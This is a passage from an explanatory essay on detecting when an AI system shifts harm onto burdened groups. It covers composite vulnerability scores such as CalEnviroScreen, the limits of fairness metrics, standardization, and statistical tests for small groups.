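That score puts the tract in the top 5 percent statewide. Someone who looked only at diesel soot (25th percentile) or traffic (15th percentile) would have missed it.

August and colleagues give three reasons for multiplying pollution by vulnerability instead of adding them. The most important is evidence that disadvantage amplifies the damage pollution does. In one study they cite, the association between long-term exposure to fine particles and heart disease in postmenopausal women was 50 percent stronger in poorer neighborhoods than in richer ones. The other two are that regulators already use multipliers to protect sensitive people, some of whom may be ten times as sensitive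 to a chemical as others, and that emergency planners commonly define risk as threat times vulnerability.

This evidence supports some kind of amplification, but it does not show that this formula is the right one. The inputs are ranks, and as August and colleagues acknowledge, a tract at the 30th percentile is not necessarily three times as badly affected as one at the 10th. So a tract that scores 60 does not necessarily have twice the risk of one that scores 30. The score ranks tracts by burden, and an evaluator still has to measure the rate of harm in each.

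### A way to choose groups, not to detect a shift

August and colleagues note that each version of the tool is a snapshot, built from data of different ages, and that the methods change between versions. The tool also cannot distinguish between people or streets within a tract. They say that nobody should use it to assess the effects of a proposed action, predict changes in cumulative impacts, or make before-and-after comparisons.

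A cumulative burden score can help an evaluator choose which groups to watch, but it does not measure whether their risk has risen, which the evaluator must know to detect a harm shift. Because the scores are relative, they could stay the same during a shift. For example, if an AI system harmed people equally in all the highest-ranked tracts, those tracts would keep their ranks.

Scores can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to risk. OEHHA reports in its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* that 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points between versions 4.0 and 5.0. Of these, 38 had previously ranked above the 75th percentile, and most of their declines came from new census boundaries.

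For the same reason, an evaluator should not update the membership of a group halfway through a study. Suppose a new ranking replaces 4,000 of group B's members with 4,000 people from group A. After the AI system arrives, the redrawn group's risk is

0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 6 = 18 per 1,000

This looks like an improvement on B's original baseline of 20, even though the 6,000 people who stayed in the group and the 4,000 who left it all face a risk of 26. The evaluator should assign people to groups using data from before the system was introduced and keep them in those groups, even if they later move or their circumstances improve.

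Tract boundaries sometimes change during a study. MTC/ABAG's *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis*, by the San Francisco Bay Area's regional planning bodies, uses population to carry old designations over to new tracts. When an old tract was split, each new tract keeps the old designation if at least half its population came from the designated area. The two versions can then be compared on one map, but differences between them still mix real changes in score with the effects of redrawn boundaries.

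### How modelling choices change the list

Disadvantage can't be measured directly, so there is nothing to check a composite score against. Its designers have to choose the indicators, the scale and the way to combine them, and other choices would have been reasonable. In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much these choices affect CalEnviroScreen 4.0. They rebuilt the tool from its documentation, matched all of the state's designations, and then varied three choices. They replaced percentiles with standardized values (which preserve the distances between tracts), averaged pollution and vulnerability instead of multiplying them, and added health measures such as the prevalence of cancer and kidney disease.

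The 2023 preprint *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* reports that 16.1 percent of tracts, or about 1,300 of 8,035, could gain or lose their designation under these alternatives. That is a large number given that only a quarter of tracts are in the top group. Replacing only the percentiles changed the designation of 5.3 percent of tracts. The ranking was least stable near the cutoff, where a tract at the 75th percentile could move across a range of 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. Designation increased a tract's funding by an estimated 104 percent (confidence interval 62 to 145 percent).

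The choice of formula can decide which tracts qualify. In one pair, the first tract scores 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population characteristics, and the second scores 6.5 and 6.1. The tool multiplies each tract's scores, giving 39.56 and 39.65, and the cutoff falls between them, so only the second tract qualifies. If the tool averaged the scores instead, the first tract would rank higher, at 6.75 against 6.3.

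Percentiles also compress extreme values. In the data for version 4.0, the typical gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles was 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th was 2.6, yet the two gaps look almost equal on a percentile scale. Huynh and colleagues regard this as an error. August and colleagues defend it as part of the design, because the tool is meant to find places with many high burdens, and preserving magnitudes could raise the scores of places with a few extreme ones. An evaluator could reasonably side with either, depending on whether the harm comes from many problems together or from one severe problem.

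Some of the choices also favor particular populations. Version 4.0 measured respiratory illness by emergency visits for asthma, which undercounts people who rarely use emergency rooms. When Huynh and colleagues used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more tracts with large immigrant populations qualified. Adding indicators for cancer and kidney disease took designations away from tracts with large Black populations, because it diluted the influence of low birth weight, which is especially common among Black infants.

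Huynh and colleagues then searched for the weights, scales and formulas that would most favor one political party. They could raise the number of designated tracts in one party's districts by up to 39 percent, or cut it by up to 34 percent. They do not suggest that anyone in California did this. A company that chose the weights after seeing how its AI system performed could hide a harmed group in the same way.

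OEHHA has accepted much of the criticism but kept the same formula in version 5.0. August and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is sensitive to which indicators it uses and how it combines them. They rely on public input, transparency and reproducible methods to prevent misuse. August and other state scientists also defended the tool in a 2025 paper. LAist's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker* quotes that paper as finding that the tool's methods favor general use "without sacrificing accuracy". When commenters asked for different weights, OEHHA replied that structural changes were not feasible for version 5.0 and that it would consider weighting while planning the next version, starting in 2027.

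The final version was also unstable relative to the draft. According to CalMatters, six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top quarter in the draft but not in the final version. An agency spokesperson attributed the differences to newer data and corrections, and called the resulting changes to Bay Area indicator scores very minor. Driverless taxis repeatedly got in the way of fire crews in the Tenderloin. An evaluator of those taxis who watched only the top quarter of tracts would have included the six tracts in January 2026 and left them out in July.

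Huynh and colleagues recommend combining several models, so that a tract qualifies if any of them selects it. California partly did this in 2022 by honoring designations from both the previous version and the new one, which reduced the model's sensitivity by 40.7 percent. Adding the researchers' alternative model would bring the reduction to 71 percent while increasing the number of designated tracts by only 10 percent.

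Huynh told CalMatters that composite scores are suitable for exploring data but not for making decisions. This criticism applies less strongly to an evaluator choosing which groups to watch. California divides a limited fund, so each tract added to the list leaves less money for the others. An evaluator can watch another group without taking anything from the groups already on the list, although each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm.

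### Federal guidance and the removal of EJScreen

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote a 2024 report on a White House tool that labeled each census tract as disadvantaged or not. The tool did not distinguish communities with one burden from those with several. The National Academies recommended cumulative scoring instead, and published tests of how each modelling decision affects the results. They also warned that closely related indicators can act as hidden weights. If a score includes three measures of poverty and one of disability, poverty has three times the influence of disability, even though each indicator has the same nominal weight.

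Huynh and colleagues tested how well each indicator in CalEnviroScreen 4.0 could predict a tract's designation by itself, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Education, which is correlated with many other indicators, scored 0.91, while pesticide exposure scored 0.52.

A second report from the National Academies, *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment*, came out in 2025. August and colleagues cite it, along with federal guidance, for the principle that an assessment must fit the particular stressors and the decision at hand. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had sponsored the report, told the Academies in November 2025 to stop all work on the project, so the pre-publication version is final.

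By then EPA had also withdrawn its own screening tool, EJScreen, which it removed from its website in February 2025. EJScreen combined pollution and demographic data for the whole country, and Mohai and Lee used it for their study of clustered burdens. WBUR (2025) reported that it was one of at least 16 federal tools on environment, health and equity to disappear under the Trump administration. As of March 2026, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Removed EJ Screen from Its Website* still listed the tool as removed. According to the Harvard program's *EPA Proposed Revision to FOIA Rule* (2026), EPA proposed in January 2026 to end faster processing and fee waivers for public-records requests based on environmental justice, arguing in part that judging such requests took too long without EJScreen.

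The Public Environmental Data Partners coalition has released a reconstruction of EJScreen, as EDGI's *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website* describes. An evaluator can use it to choose groups outside California, but should check how old the data behind each indicator is.

### A proposal for AI evaluations

*Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) offers a conceptual framework for auditing algorithms and argues that auditors should learn from the environmental justice movement's concern with who bears risk, whose experience counts and who takes part in decisions. The procedure described here, which uses cumulative burden to define the groups in an AI evaluation, is a proposal and not an established method.

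The evaluator would first choose burdens relevant to the harm. For collisions with driverless cars, these might include walking slowly, poor eyesight, a street without sidewalks and a long journey to a trauma center, while CalEnviroScreen's pesticide and groundwater indicators would be useless. For an invented hospital program that decides which patients staff see first, an evaluator might choose five burdens that make waiting more dangerous or symptoms easier to miss: chronic illness, low income, limited English, living alone and having no regular doctor.

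The evaluator then needs a rule for combining the burdens. A score like CalEnviroScreen's would work, but counting burdens is simpler and applies easily to individuals. MTC/ABAG uses a rule of this type to identify Equity Priority Communities. A census tract qualifies if it exceeds the set threshold for low income and also exceeds either the threshold for people of color or at least three of six others, which include disability, age and having no car. For the hospital program, the evaluator could place everyone with three or more of the five burdens in the most burdened group. Suppose this rule selects exactly the 10,000 members of group B.

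The indicators should not include any outcome that the AI system might change. If the system leads to more emergency visits and the score counts those visits, people would enter the burdened group because the system harmed them. Using only data from before the system was deployed avoids this.

The evaluator should choose the burdens, the rule and the cutoffs before seeing any results, and publish them. Publishing them also gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. After residents of Bayview-Hunters Point in San Francisco questioned their scores in the draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0, OEHHA found that it had left out some diesel emissions and put a large hazardous waste producer in the wrong location. It corrected both errors in the final version.

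Finally, the evaluator would repeat the analysis with other rules, also chosen in advance. The next table shows invented results in which each rule selects 10,000 people but includes a different share of group B.

| Rule for selecting 10,000 people | Share who belong to B | Risk per 1,000, before | Risk per 1,000, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more burdens | 100% | 20 | 26 | +6 |
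| Chronic illness counts double | 80% | 18 | 22 | +4 |
| Average of percentile scores | 50% | 15 | 16 | +1 |
| Lowest incomes only | 30% | 13 | 12 | −1 |

A real evaluator would not know the figures in the second column but could still learn from the last column. Three rules that combine burdens show a rise and the one based on income alone does not, which suggests that the added harm falls on people with several problems at once. If only one of many rules had shown a rise, chance would be a more likely explanation. The evaluator should name one rule in advance as the main test and report the results for the others, whatever they are.

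Tests of single attributes are still necessary because a composite score finds people with many burdens but can miss people with one severe burden. Koopman and Widen's construction worker in yellow could be young, healthy and well paid, and so score low on almost any index of disadvantage. If the evaluator also uses the score to choose groups and then gives extra weight to harm to those groups, they may count the same vulnerability twice.

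### When a neighborhood score mislabels a person

CalEnviroScreen scores census tracts, and many people differ from the average resident of their tract. The National Academies acknowledge that large disparities in health and well-being can exist within a single tract. An evaluator who labels everyone in a high-scoring tract as vulnerable will include some prosperous, healthy people and leave out poor and sick people who live elsewhere.

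The score of one tract in Hunters Point fell sharply between versions 4.0 and 5.0, while the population doubled within the same boundaries. OEHHA thinks that wealthier residents probably moved into newly built housing, and it acknowledges that the lower score does not mean conditions improved for people who already lived there. The agency has added a warning to its map for tracts with such large changes.

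Mislabelling makes a harm shift harder to see. Suppose an evaluator of the invented system knows only people's addresses, and that 6,000 members of group B and 14,000 members of group A live in high-scoring tracts. The other 4,000 members of group B live in tracts with lower scores. Risk in the high-scoring tracts then falls from 13 to 12 per 1,000, because group B's share of the residents there, *p*, is only 30 percent. The evaluator would see an improvement in the high-scoring tracts and miss the 60 harms added to group B.

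This is a serious objection to using neighborhood scores alone, but it applies more to some burdens than others. Dirty air, missing sidewalks and distance from a hospital affect most people in a neighborhood, so an address can indicate them reasonably well. Illness, income and language vary between households, so the evaluator should measure them for each person where possible. Hospitals already record some of this information. For the rest, the evaluator could survey a random sample of residents in each tract to estimate how many have the burdens included in its score.

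Individual records also have gaps. OEHHA notes that census surveys may undercount undocumented and homeless people, and a hospital's records omit anyone who never reached the hospital. Where personal data are missing, a neighborhood score may be the only way to look for harm to these people. A rise in risk in high-scoring tracts, relative to a sound baseline, is evidence that harm has shifted onto their residents as a group, even though the evaluator cannot tell which households bear it.

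## Statistics that separate a shift from an unequal gain

An evaluator can identify a harm shift only by measuring each group's change from its own baseline. Most of the usual statistics compare one group with another, so they measure inequality. Inequality can grow even when every group gains, and it can shrink when one group loses.

Here *a* and *b* are the risks per 1,000 in groups A and B, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the baseline risks. The table covers the invented example and a rival system, also invented, that cuts A's risk from 10 to 4 and B's from 20 to 12.

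| Statistic | Formula | Before | AI system | Rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A's risk | *a* − *a*₀ | | −4 | −6 |
| Change in B's risk | *b* − *b*₀ | | +6 | −8 |
| Largest increase in any group | the larger of these two changes | | +6 | −6 |
| Gap, or risk difference | *b* − *a* | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Risk ratio | *b* ÷ *a* | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| B's share of total harm | 10*b* ÷ (90*a* + 10*b*) | 18.2% | 32.5% | 25.0% |

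The rival system reduces total harm from 1,100 to 480, and B's members gain more per person than A's. The "largest increase" is negative because even the group that gained least became safer by 6 per 1,000. But the risk ratio and B's share of harm both rise, as they do in the harm shift. An evaluator who relied on either figure would wrongly conclude that the rival system had hurt group B.

The gap gives the right answer in the invented example, but it is no more reliable in general. It changes by (*b* − *b*₀) − (*a* − *a*₀), which is only the difference between the two groups' changes in risk. If A's risk had fallen from 10 to 0 while B's stayed at 20, the gap would have doubled, as it does in the example, without any added harm to B.

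A harm shift has occurred if total harm falls but harm to at least one group rises. With real data, the largest of many estimated group changes will often be above zero by chance, so each estimate needs a confidence interval. Indexes that give extra weight to harm in some groups can help judge how bad an outcome is, but they aren't needed for this test.

### Absolute and relative disparity

Health researchers call the gap an absolute disparity and the ratio a relative disparity, and they disagree about which to use. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, worked out when the two move in opposite directions. If both groups' risks fall, the gap narrows while the ratio rises whenever

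(*b*₀ − *a*₀) × (*a* − *a*₀) ÷ *a*₀ < (*b* − *b*₀) − (*a* − *a*₀) < 0

For the rival system, the left side is 10 × (−6) ÷ 10 = −6 and the middle is −8 − (−6) = −2. The gap narrowed by 2, but the ratio would have fallen only if the gap had narrowed by more than 6.

Such disagreements are common. Moonesinghe and Beckles calculated how often they would arise if both risks changed in the same direction by random amounts. When the groups started with risks of 20 and 19 percent, the gap and the ratio moved in the same direction 97 percent of the time. When the risks were 20 and 0.1 percent, they did so only half the time. The same calculations imply a figure of 75 percent when one group's risk is twice the other's, as B's is.

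Infant mortality in the United States is a real example. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and white infant mortality rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the ratio rose from 1.64 to 2.07. These figures imply that deaths fell from about 44 to 18 per 1,000 among Black infants and from about 27 to 9 among white infants. Heart disease in England followed the same pattern, according to *Unequal Trends in Coronary Heart Disease Mortality by Socioeconomic Circumstances, England 1982–2006*. Death rates fell at every level of deprivation. Among men, the gap between the most and least deprived groups narrowed from 300 to 190 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio rose.

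*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, a comparison of maternal and child health across countries, found that the gap and the ratio between groups both vary with the overall level of harm. When an outcome is very rare, the gap is almost certain to be small. The researcher James Scanlan has argued that rising ratios are nearly inevitable as death rates fall, but some countries in the comparison had kept their ratios low. An AI system that prevents most injuries may therefore narrow the gap and raise the ratio even if it does not favor either group.

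*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on maternal, newborn and child health, treats the two measures as complementary. Using both describes inequality more fully but does not identify a harm shift. Both measures rise whenever the riskier group's risk goes up and the other group's goes down, as in the invented example. They also rise in some unequal gains, such as when B's risk falls from 20 to 19 and A's falls from 10 to 6.

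A narrower gap is more informative, at least when there are only two groups and their sizes stay the same. If B's risk rose while total harm fell, A's risk must have fallen, so the gap widened. A narrower gap therefore rules out a harm shift onto B, but not onto A. If A's risk rose from 10 to 10.5 and B's fell from 20 to 10, total harm would drop to 1,045 and the gap would almost disappear, but group A would suffer 45 more harms.

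### Fairness measures taken at one time

Most fairness measures in computer science describe a single system at a single time, without a baseline. They also don't measure harm directly. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. Of the 367 that concerned fairness, 87.5 percent assessed the model or its output. The reviewers found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

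One popular standard, equalized odds, requires a system to have the same rates of missed cases and false alarms in every group. Suppose that each harm in the invented example is an urgent case that a hospital missed, and that group B has many more urgent cases per person than group A:

| | Urgent cases | Missed, old practice | Missed, AI system | Missed, rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,400 | 900 (16.7%) | 540 (10.0%) | 360 (6.7%) |
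| Group B | 2,600 | 200 (7.7%) | 260 (10.0%) | 120 (4.6%) |

If false alarms are also equally common in both groups, the AI system satisfies equalized odds, even though it misses 60 more of B's cases than staff did before. The rival system misses fewer cases in each group than staff did, but it fails equalized odds because it misses a larger share of A's cases than of B's.

Unequal error rates are poor evidence that a system was badly built. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if their health or circumstances differ. Forcing the rates to match can also do harm. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes "levelling down", in which developers reach parity partly by making a system worse for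 the groups it served best. In medicine, that can mean missing more sick people in one group without finding any more in another. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) found that common fairness criteria can also harm the groups they are meant to protect, where a system built without them would not.

The four-fifths rule, from American employment guidelines adopted in 1978, flags a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. Computer scientists have turned it into a general test of whether groups receive good outcomes at similar rates. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the result depends on whether an analyst counts good outcomes or bad ones.

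For rare harms, this choice makes a large difference. With the AI system, 974 of every 1,000 people in B stay safe, compared with 994 in A, a ratio of 974 ÷ 994 = 0.98. The system passes, and would keep passing until B's risk reached about 205 per 1,000. If an analyst instead divided the lower harm rate by the higher one, the old practice would fail, at 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The rival system would fail by more, at 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33, although it made both groups safer.

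American courts have never given the rule much weight and, as Watkins and colleagues explain, prefer tests of statistical significance. The rule may soon lose its official backing too. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines inconsistent with federal employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review.

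Worst-group accuracy, another common measure, is a system's accuracy for the group it serves worst. For harm, an evaluator could similarly report the highest risk in any group. If that figure rises above the highest baseline risk, at least one group must be worse off. But the figure can also fall when harm shifts. If B's risk dropped from 20 to 15 while a third group's rose from 5 to 8, the highest risk would fall and the evaluator would miss the third group's increase.

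Repeating a fairness measure over time helps only if the evaluator also looks at each group separately. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict complications after surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They measured calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual rates. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women but got worse for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the original. An evaluator who watched only the gap would have preferred the outdated model. The study measured prediction quality, so it does not show that either version injured anyone.

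*Loss-Aversively Fair Classification* (2021) comes closer to a test for harm shifts. It notes that research on fair algorithms had ignored the status quo, and proposes training each new system so that no group receives fewer beneficial outcomes than under the existing one. This adds the missing baseline, but the rate of beneficial outcomes, such as approvals, may still measure harm poorly.

### When group size or exposure changes

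Even comparing a group with its own past can mislead if the group has changed. B's share of total harm is especially sensitive to group size. If B grew from 10,000 to 20,000 people and nobody's risk changed, its share would rise from 18 to 31 percent.

Changes within a group are harder to notice. Suppose that group B contains people with mild and severe illness, and that the proportions change for reasons unrelated to the AI system. The table shows two possible results, with risks per 1,000:

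| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Group B's risk | Standardized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8,000 people, risk 10 | 2,000 people, risk 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent shift | 6,000 people, risk 6 | 4,000 people, risk 56 | 26 | 16 |
| Hidden shift | 9,500 people, risk 16 | 500 people, risk 66 | 18.5 | 26 |

In the apparent shift, the system reduced harms by 4 per 1,000 for both kinds of patient, but B's risk rose from 20 to 26 per 1,000 because more of its members were severely ill than before. In the hidden shift, harms rose by 6 per 1,000 for both kinds of patient, but B's risk fell because most of the severely ill had left the group. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

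Standardization removes the effect of the changing mix by applying the same proportions before and after:

standardized risk = Σ (subgroup's share of a fixed reference population × subgroup's risk)

The last column uses B's original mix, 80 percent mildly ill and 20 percent severely ill. For the apparent shift, that gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 56 = 16, a fall of 4. For the hidden shift, it gives 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 66 = 26, a rise of 6.

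An evaluator could also use the new mix as the reference. In the apparent shift, the new mix would have had a risk of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 under the old practice, which is B's true baseline. The observed rise of 6 combines an increase of 10 from the sicker population with a decrease of 4 from the system.

Exposure can change in the same way. Suppose B's members each make 100 car trips a year, with 0.2 harms per 1,000 trips, or 20 harms per 1,000 people. After an automated taxi service arrives, the risk per trip falls to 0.13 harms per 1,000 trips, but the number of trips doubles, so the annual rate rises to 26 harms per 1,000 people. If a new shopping center caused the extra travel, the rate would have been 40 without the service, so the service protected people. If the service itself caused the extra travel, the baseline remains 20 and the service caused the rise, though the extra trips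 may be worth it to the people who take them.

An evaluator should standardize only for changes the system did not cause. For illness, that means adjusting for how ill each patient was before the system's first decision.

Standardization can also help explain differences between groups. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's characteristics, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the difference disappears, the group's characteristics account for it. In US census data, recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial groups for a model predicting income than for one predicting public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if a model performs poorly for people with certain characteristics because its training data contained few of them, reweighting may make the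 poor performance look like an ordinary difference between populations.

The reference population matters most when a system helps some members of a group and harms others. Suppose the risk for B's mildly ill members falls from 10 to 6 per 1,000, while the risk for its severely ill members rises from 60 to 70. With the original mix of 80 percent mildly ill and 20 percent severely ill, B's overall risk falls by 1.2 per 1,000. With the new mix of 60 and 40 percent, it rises by 1.6. The evaluator should report the two subgroups separately, since the severely ill are worse off under either mix.

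Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, found a similar reversal in census data on employment. They compared models updated at fixed intervals with the original models left unchanged. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points. When they weighted records to represent the population, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. Updating raised the false-positive rate for Black people in both cases, by 0.56 points with equal weights and 1.06 points with population weights. Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors specify their weights and report every group's error rates under both the updated and the unchanged model.

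## Detecting shifts in small groups with few events

The calculations so far have mostly treated each group's rates as exact. In practice, an evaluator observes a limited number of people and far fewer harms, and the number of harms varies by chance. This variation matters most in small groups, and the people most at risk often belong to small groups.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a trial places *n* members of group B under the old practice and *n* under the AI system, with true risks *p*₀ and *p*₁. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of

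SE = √([*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ *n*)

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level treats a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. For a power of 80 percent, the true difference has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²
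*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0253) ÷ 0.006² ≈ 9,800

The two arms together need 19,600 people, almost twice as many as the invented group B contains. Enrolling every member of B, with 5,000 in each arm, gives only 52 percent power. With 1,000 in each arm, power falls to about 15 percent, and evaluators should expect 20 harms in one arm and 26 in the other. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 7 fewer harms per 1,000 to 19 more.

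Group A's gain is much easier to detect, requiring about 7,800 of A's 90,000 members in each arm. If evaluators recruited only that many from A, and recruited from B in proportion to its share of the population, each arm would include about 870 members of B. The trial would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit to A and a 13 percent chance of detecting the harm to B.

Shifts are even harder to detect in smaller, more specific groups. A group of 100 people with B's baseline risk would need six harms, triple the expected number, to pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, even if the baseline were known exactly. If the risk had risen to 26 per 1,000, the test would detect the increase about one time in 20. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also found that power fell sharply as subgroups became more specific,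 and that the usual approximate p-values were unreliable in very small ones. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), if a model rejects 90 percent of all applicants, a test cannot establish unequal treatment of a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the model rejects all of them.

### What zero harms can rule out

A small trial may record no harm in a group. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after zero harms among *n* people, the upper 95 percent limit on the risk is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. Drug safety specialists also apply it to subgroups defined by age or sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

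If none of 100 members of group B were harmed, we could rule out a risk above 30 per 1,000, but we could not tell a risk of 20 per 1,000 from one of 26. A group of that size would have no harms 13 percent of the time at the lower risk and 7 percent of the time at the higher one.

The rule is more useful for rare, serious harms. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few liver problems anyway, so they added a comparison group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm before being reassured by a count of zero.

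A finding of "no significant difference" can be just as weak. If B's risk rose by 30 percent, a study with 1,000 people in each arm would still find no significant difference about 85 percent of the time. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) gives three possible explanations for a clean audit: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The reported result looks the same in each case. Evaluators should therefore publish the confidence interval, which shows how large a rise is still consistent with the data.

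### Non-inferiority and the burden of proof

An ordinary test assumes that the system did not change B's risk and checks for evidence against that assumption. A non-inferiority test assumes that B's risk rose by at least a fixed margin. The system passes only if the data make such a rise implausible, which in practice means that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise must be below the margin.

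Passing requires a lot of data even when the system is harmless. If B's true risk stays at 20 per 1,000, an 80 percent chance of passing requires:

| Margin per 1,000 | Added harms allowed among B's 10,000 members | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 77,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 19,200 |
| 6 | 60 | 8,500 |
| 7.8 | 78 | 5,000 |

Only the last row is feasible with group B alone, and its margin is larger than the harm in the invented example. Evaluators who chose the margin to suit the available sample could therefore approve a system that causes the shift they were trying to detect. The required sample is smaller if the system helps B. If it cut B's risk to 16 per 1,000, a margin of 2 would require about 7,700 people in each arm.

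*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's account of testing software that reviews requests for medical treatment, treats the margin as a judgment about the particular use rather than a statistical convention. To set it for a harm shift, evaluators could start with how many added harms would be tolerable given their severity, and consult the people who would bear them. The margin should be much smaller for deaths than for bruises. With a margin of zero, a system that leaves risk unchanged would not have a good chance of passing, however large the sample.

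The choice of test also affects who is disadvantaged when data are scarce. An ordinary test favors the developer because a small sample rarely provides statistically significant evidence of harm. Some AI audits use tests of this kind. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), one null hypothesis is that the model performs well in every subgroup above a minimum size. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model by checking whether confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero, so wider intervals can make certification easier.

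A non-inferiority test gives the developer a reason to collect more data on small groups, and the developer is usually best placed to do so. But requiring systems to pass for every small group could block some that would help those groups. Evaluators can separate inconclusive results from failures and, for the inconclusive ones, extend the trial or pool data from several cities. The trial with 1,000 people in each arm is inconclusive because its interval, from −7 to +19, neither establishes a harm nor rules out a large one.

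### Testing many groups

Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, tests each group at 0.25 percent, which is 5 percent divided by 20. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent, but detecting B's rise then requires about 18,600 people in each arm. With 5,000 in each arm, the power to detect it falls from 52 percent to 15 percent.

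The evaluator can avoid much of this loss of power by naming B in advance as the only main test. B can then be tested at the full 5 percent level, and results for the other 19 groups serve as leads for later study. This works well when there is a good reason, such as a composite vulnerability score, to expect harm in B, but badly when the harm falls on a group nobody thought of.

False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues use, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05*k*/20. It finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below its limit, then flags the groups with the *k* smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest exceed 0.05. The limits for those four are 0.0025, 0.005,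 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags all four groups, while Bonferroni flags only the first. False-discovery control suits an early screen, where missing a harmed group may be worse than investigating an unharmed one.

Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate all the groups together. They pull each group's result toward the average, with a stronger pull on noisier results:

estimate = *w* × (group's observed change) + (1 − *w*) × (average change)
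*w* = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is how much the true changes vary between groups. Statisticians call it borrowing strength when each group's estimate also draws on data from the other groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) considers trials with roughly 10 to 30 planned subgroups and cites simulations where these methods had substantially lower average error than separate estimates.

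Lower error on average can still mean a larger error for the one group that differs from the rest. Suppose the average change is −3 per 1,000, τ is 3, and the trial happens to observe B's true rise of 6:

| Members of B in each arm | Weight on B's own result | Estimated change in B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | +1.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.91 | +5.2 |

In the smallest trial, the model estimates a benefit for B, although B was harmed. It would still put the probability of harm to B at 29 percent, and an evaluator should report that probability along with the unadjusted figure. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes variants that borrow less information across groups when the groups differ widely, or that borrow only within clusters of similar groups. For B, borrowing from other heavily burdened groups would be more defensible than borrowing from the whole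 population.

### Searching for groups nobody named

Software can look for harmed groups that an evaluator would not think to list. One approach tests for multicalibration, which requires predicted risks to match actual rates within every subgroup in a large collection. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies made little use of earlier methods, partly because engineers had to specify the subgroups by hand. Its method, developed at Meta, does not require engineers to specify them.

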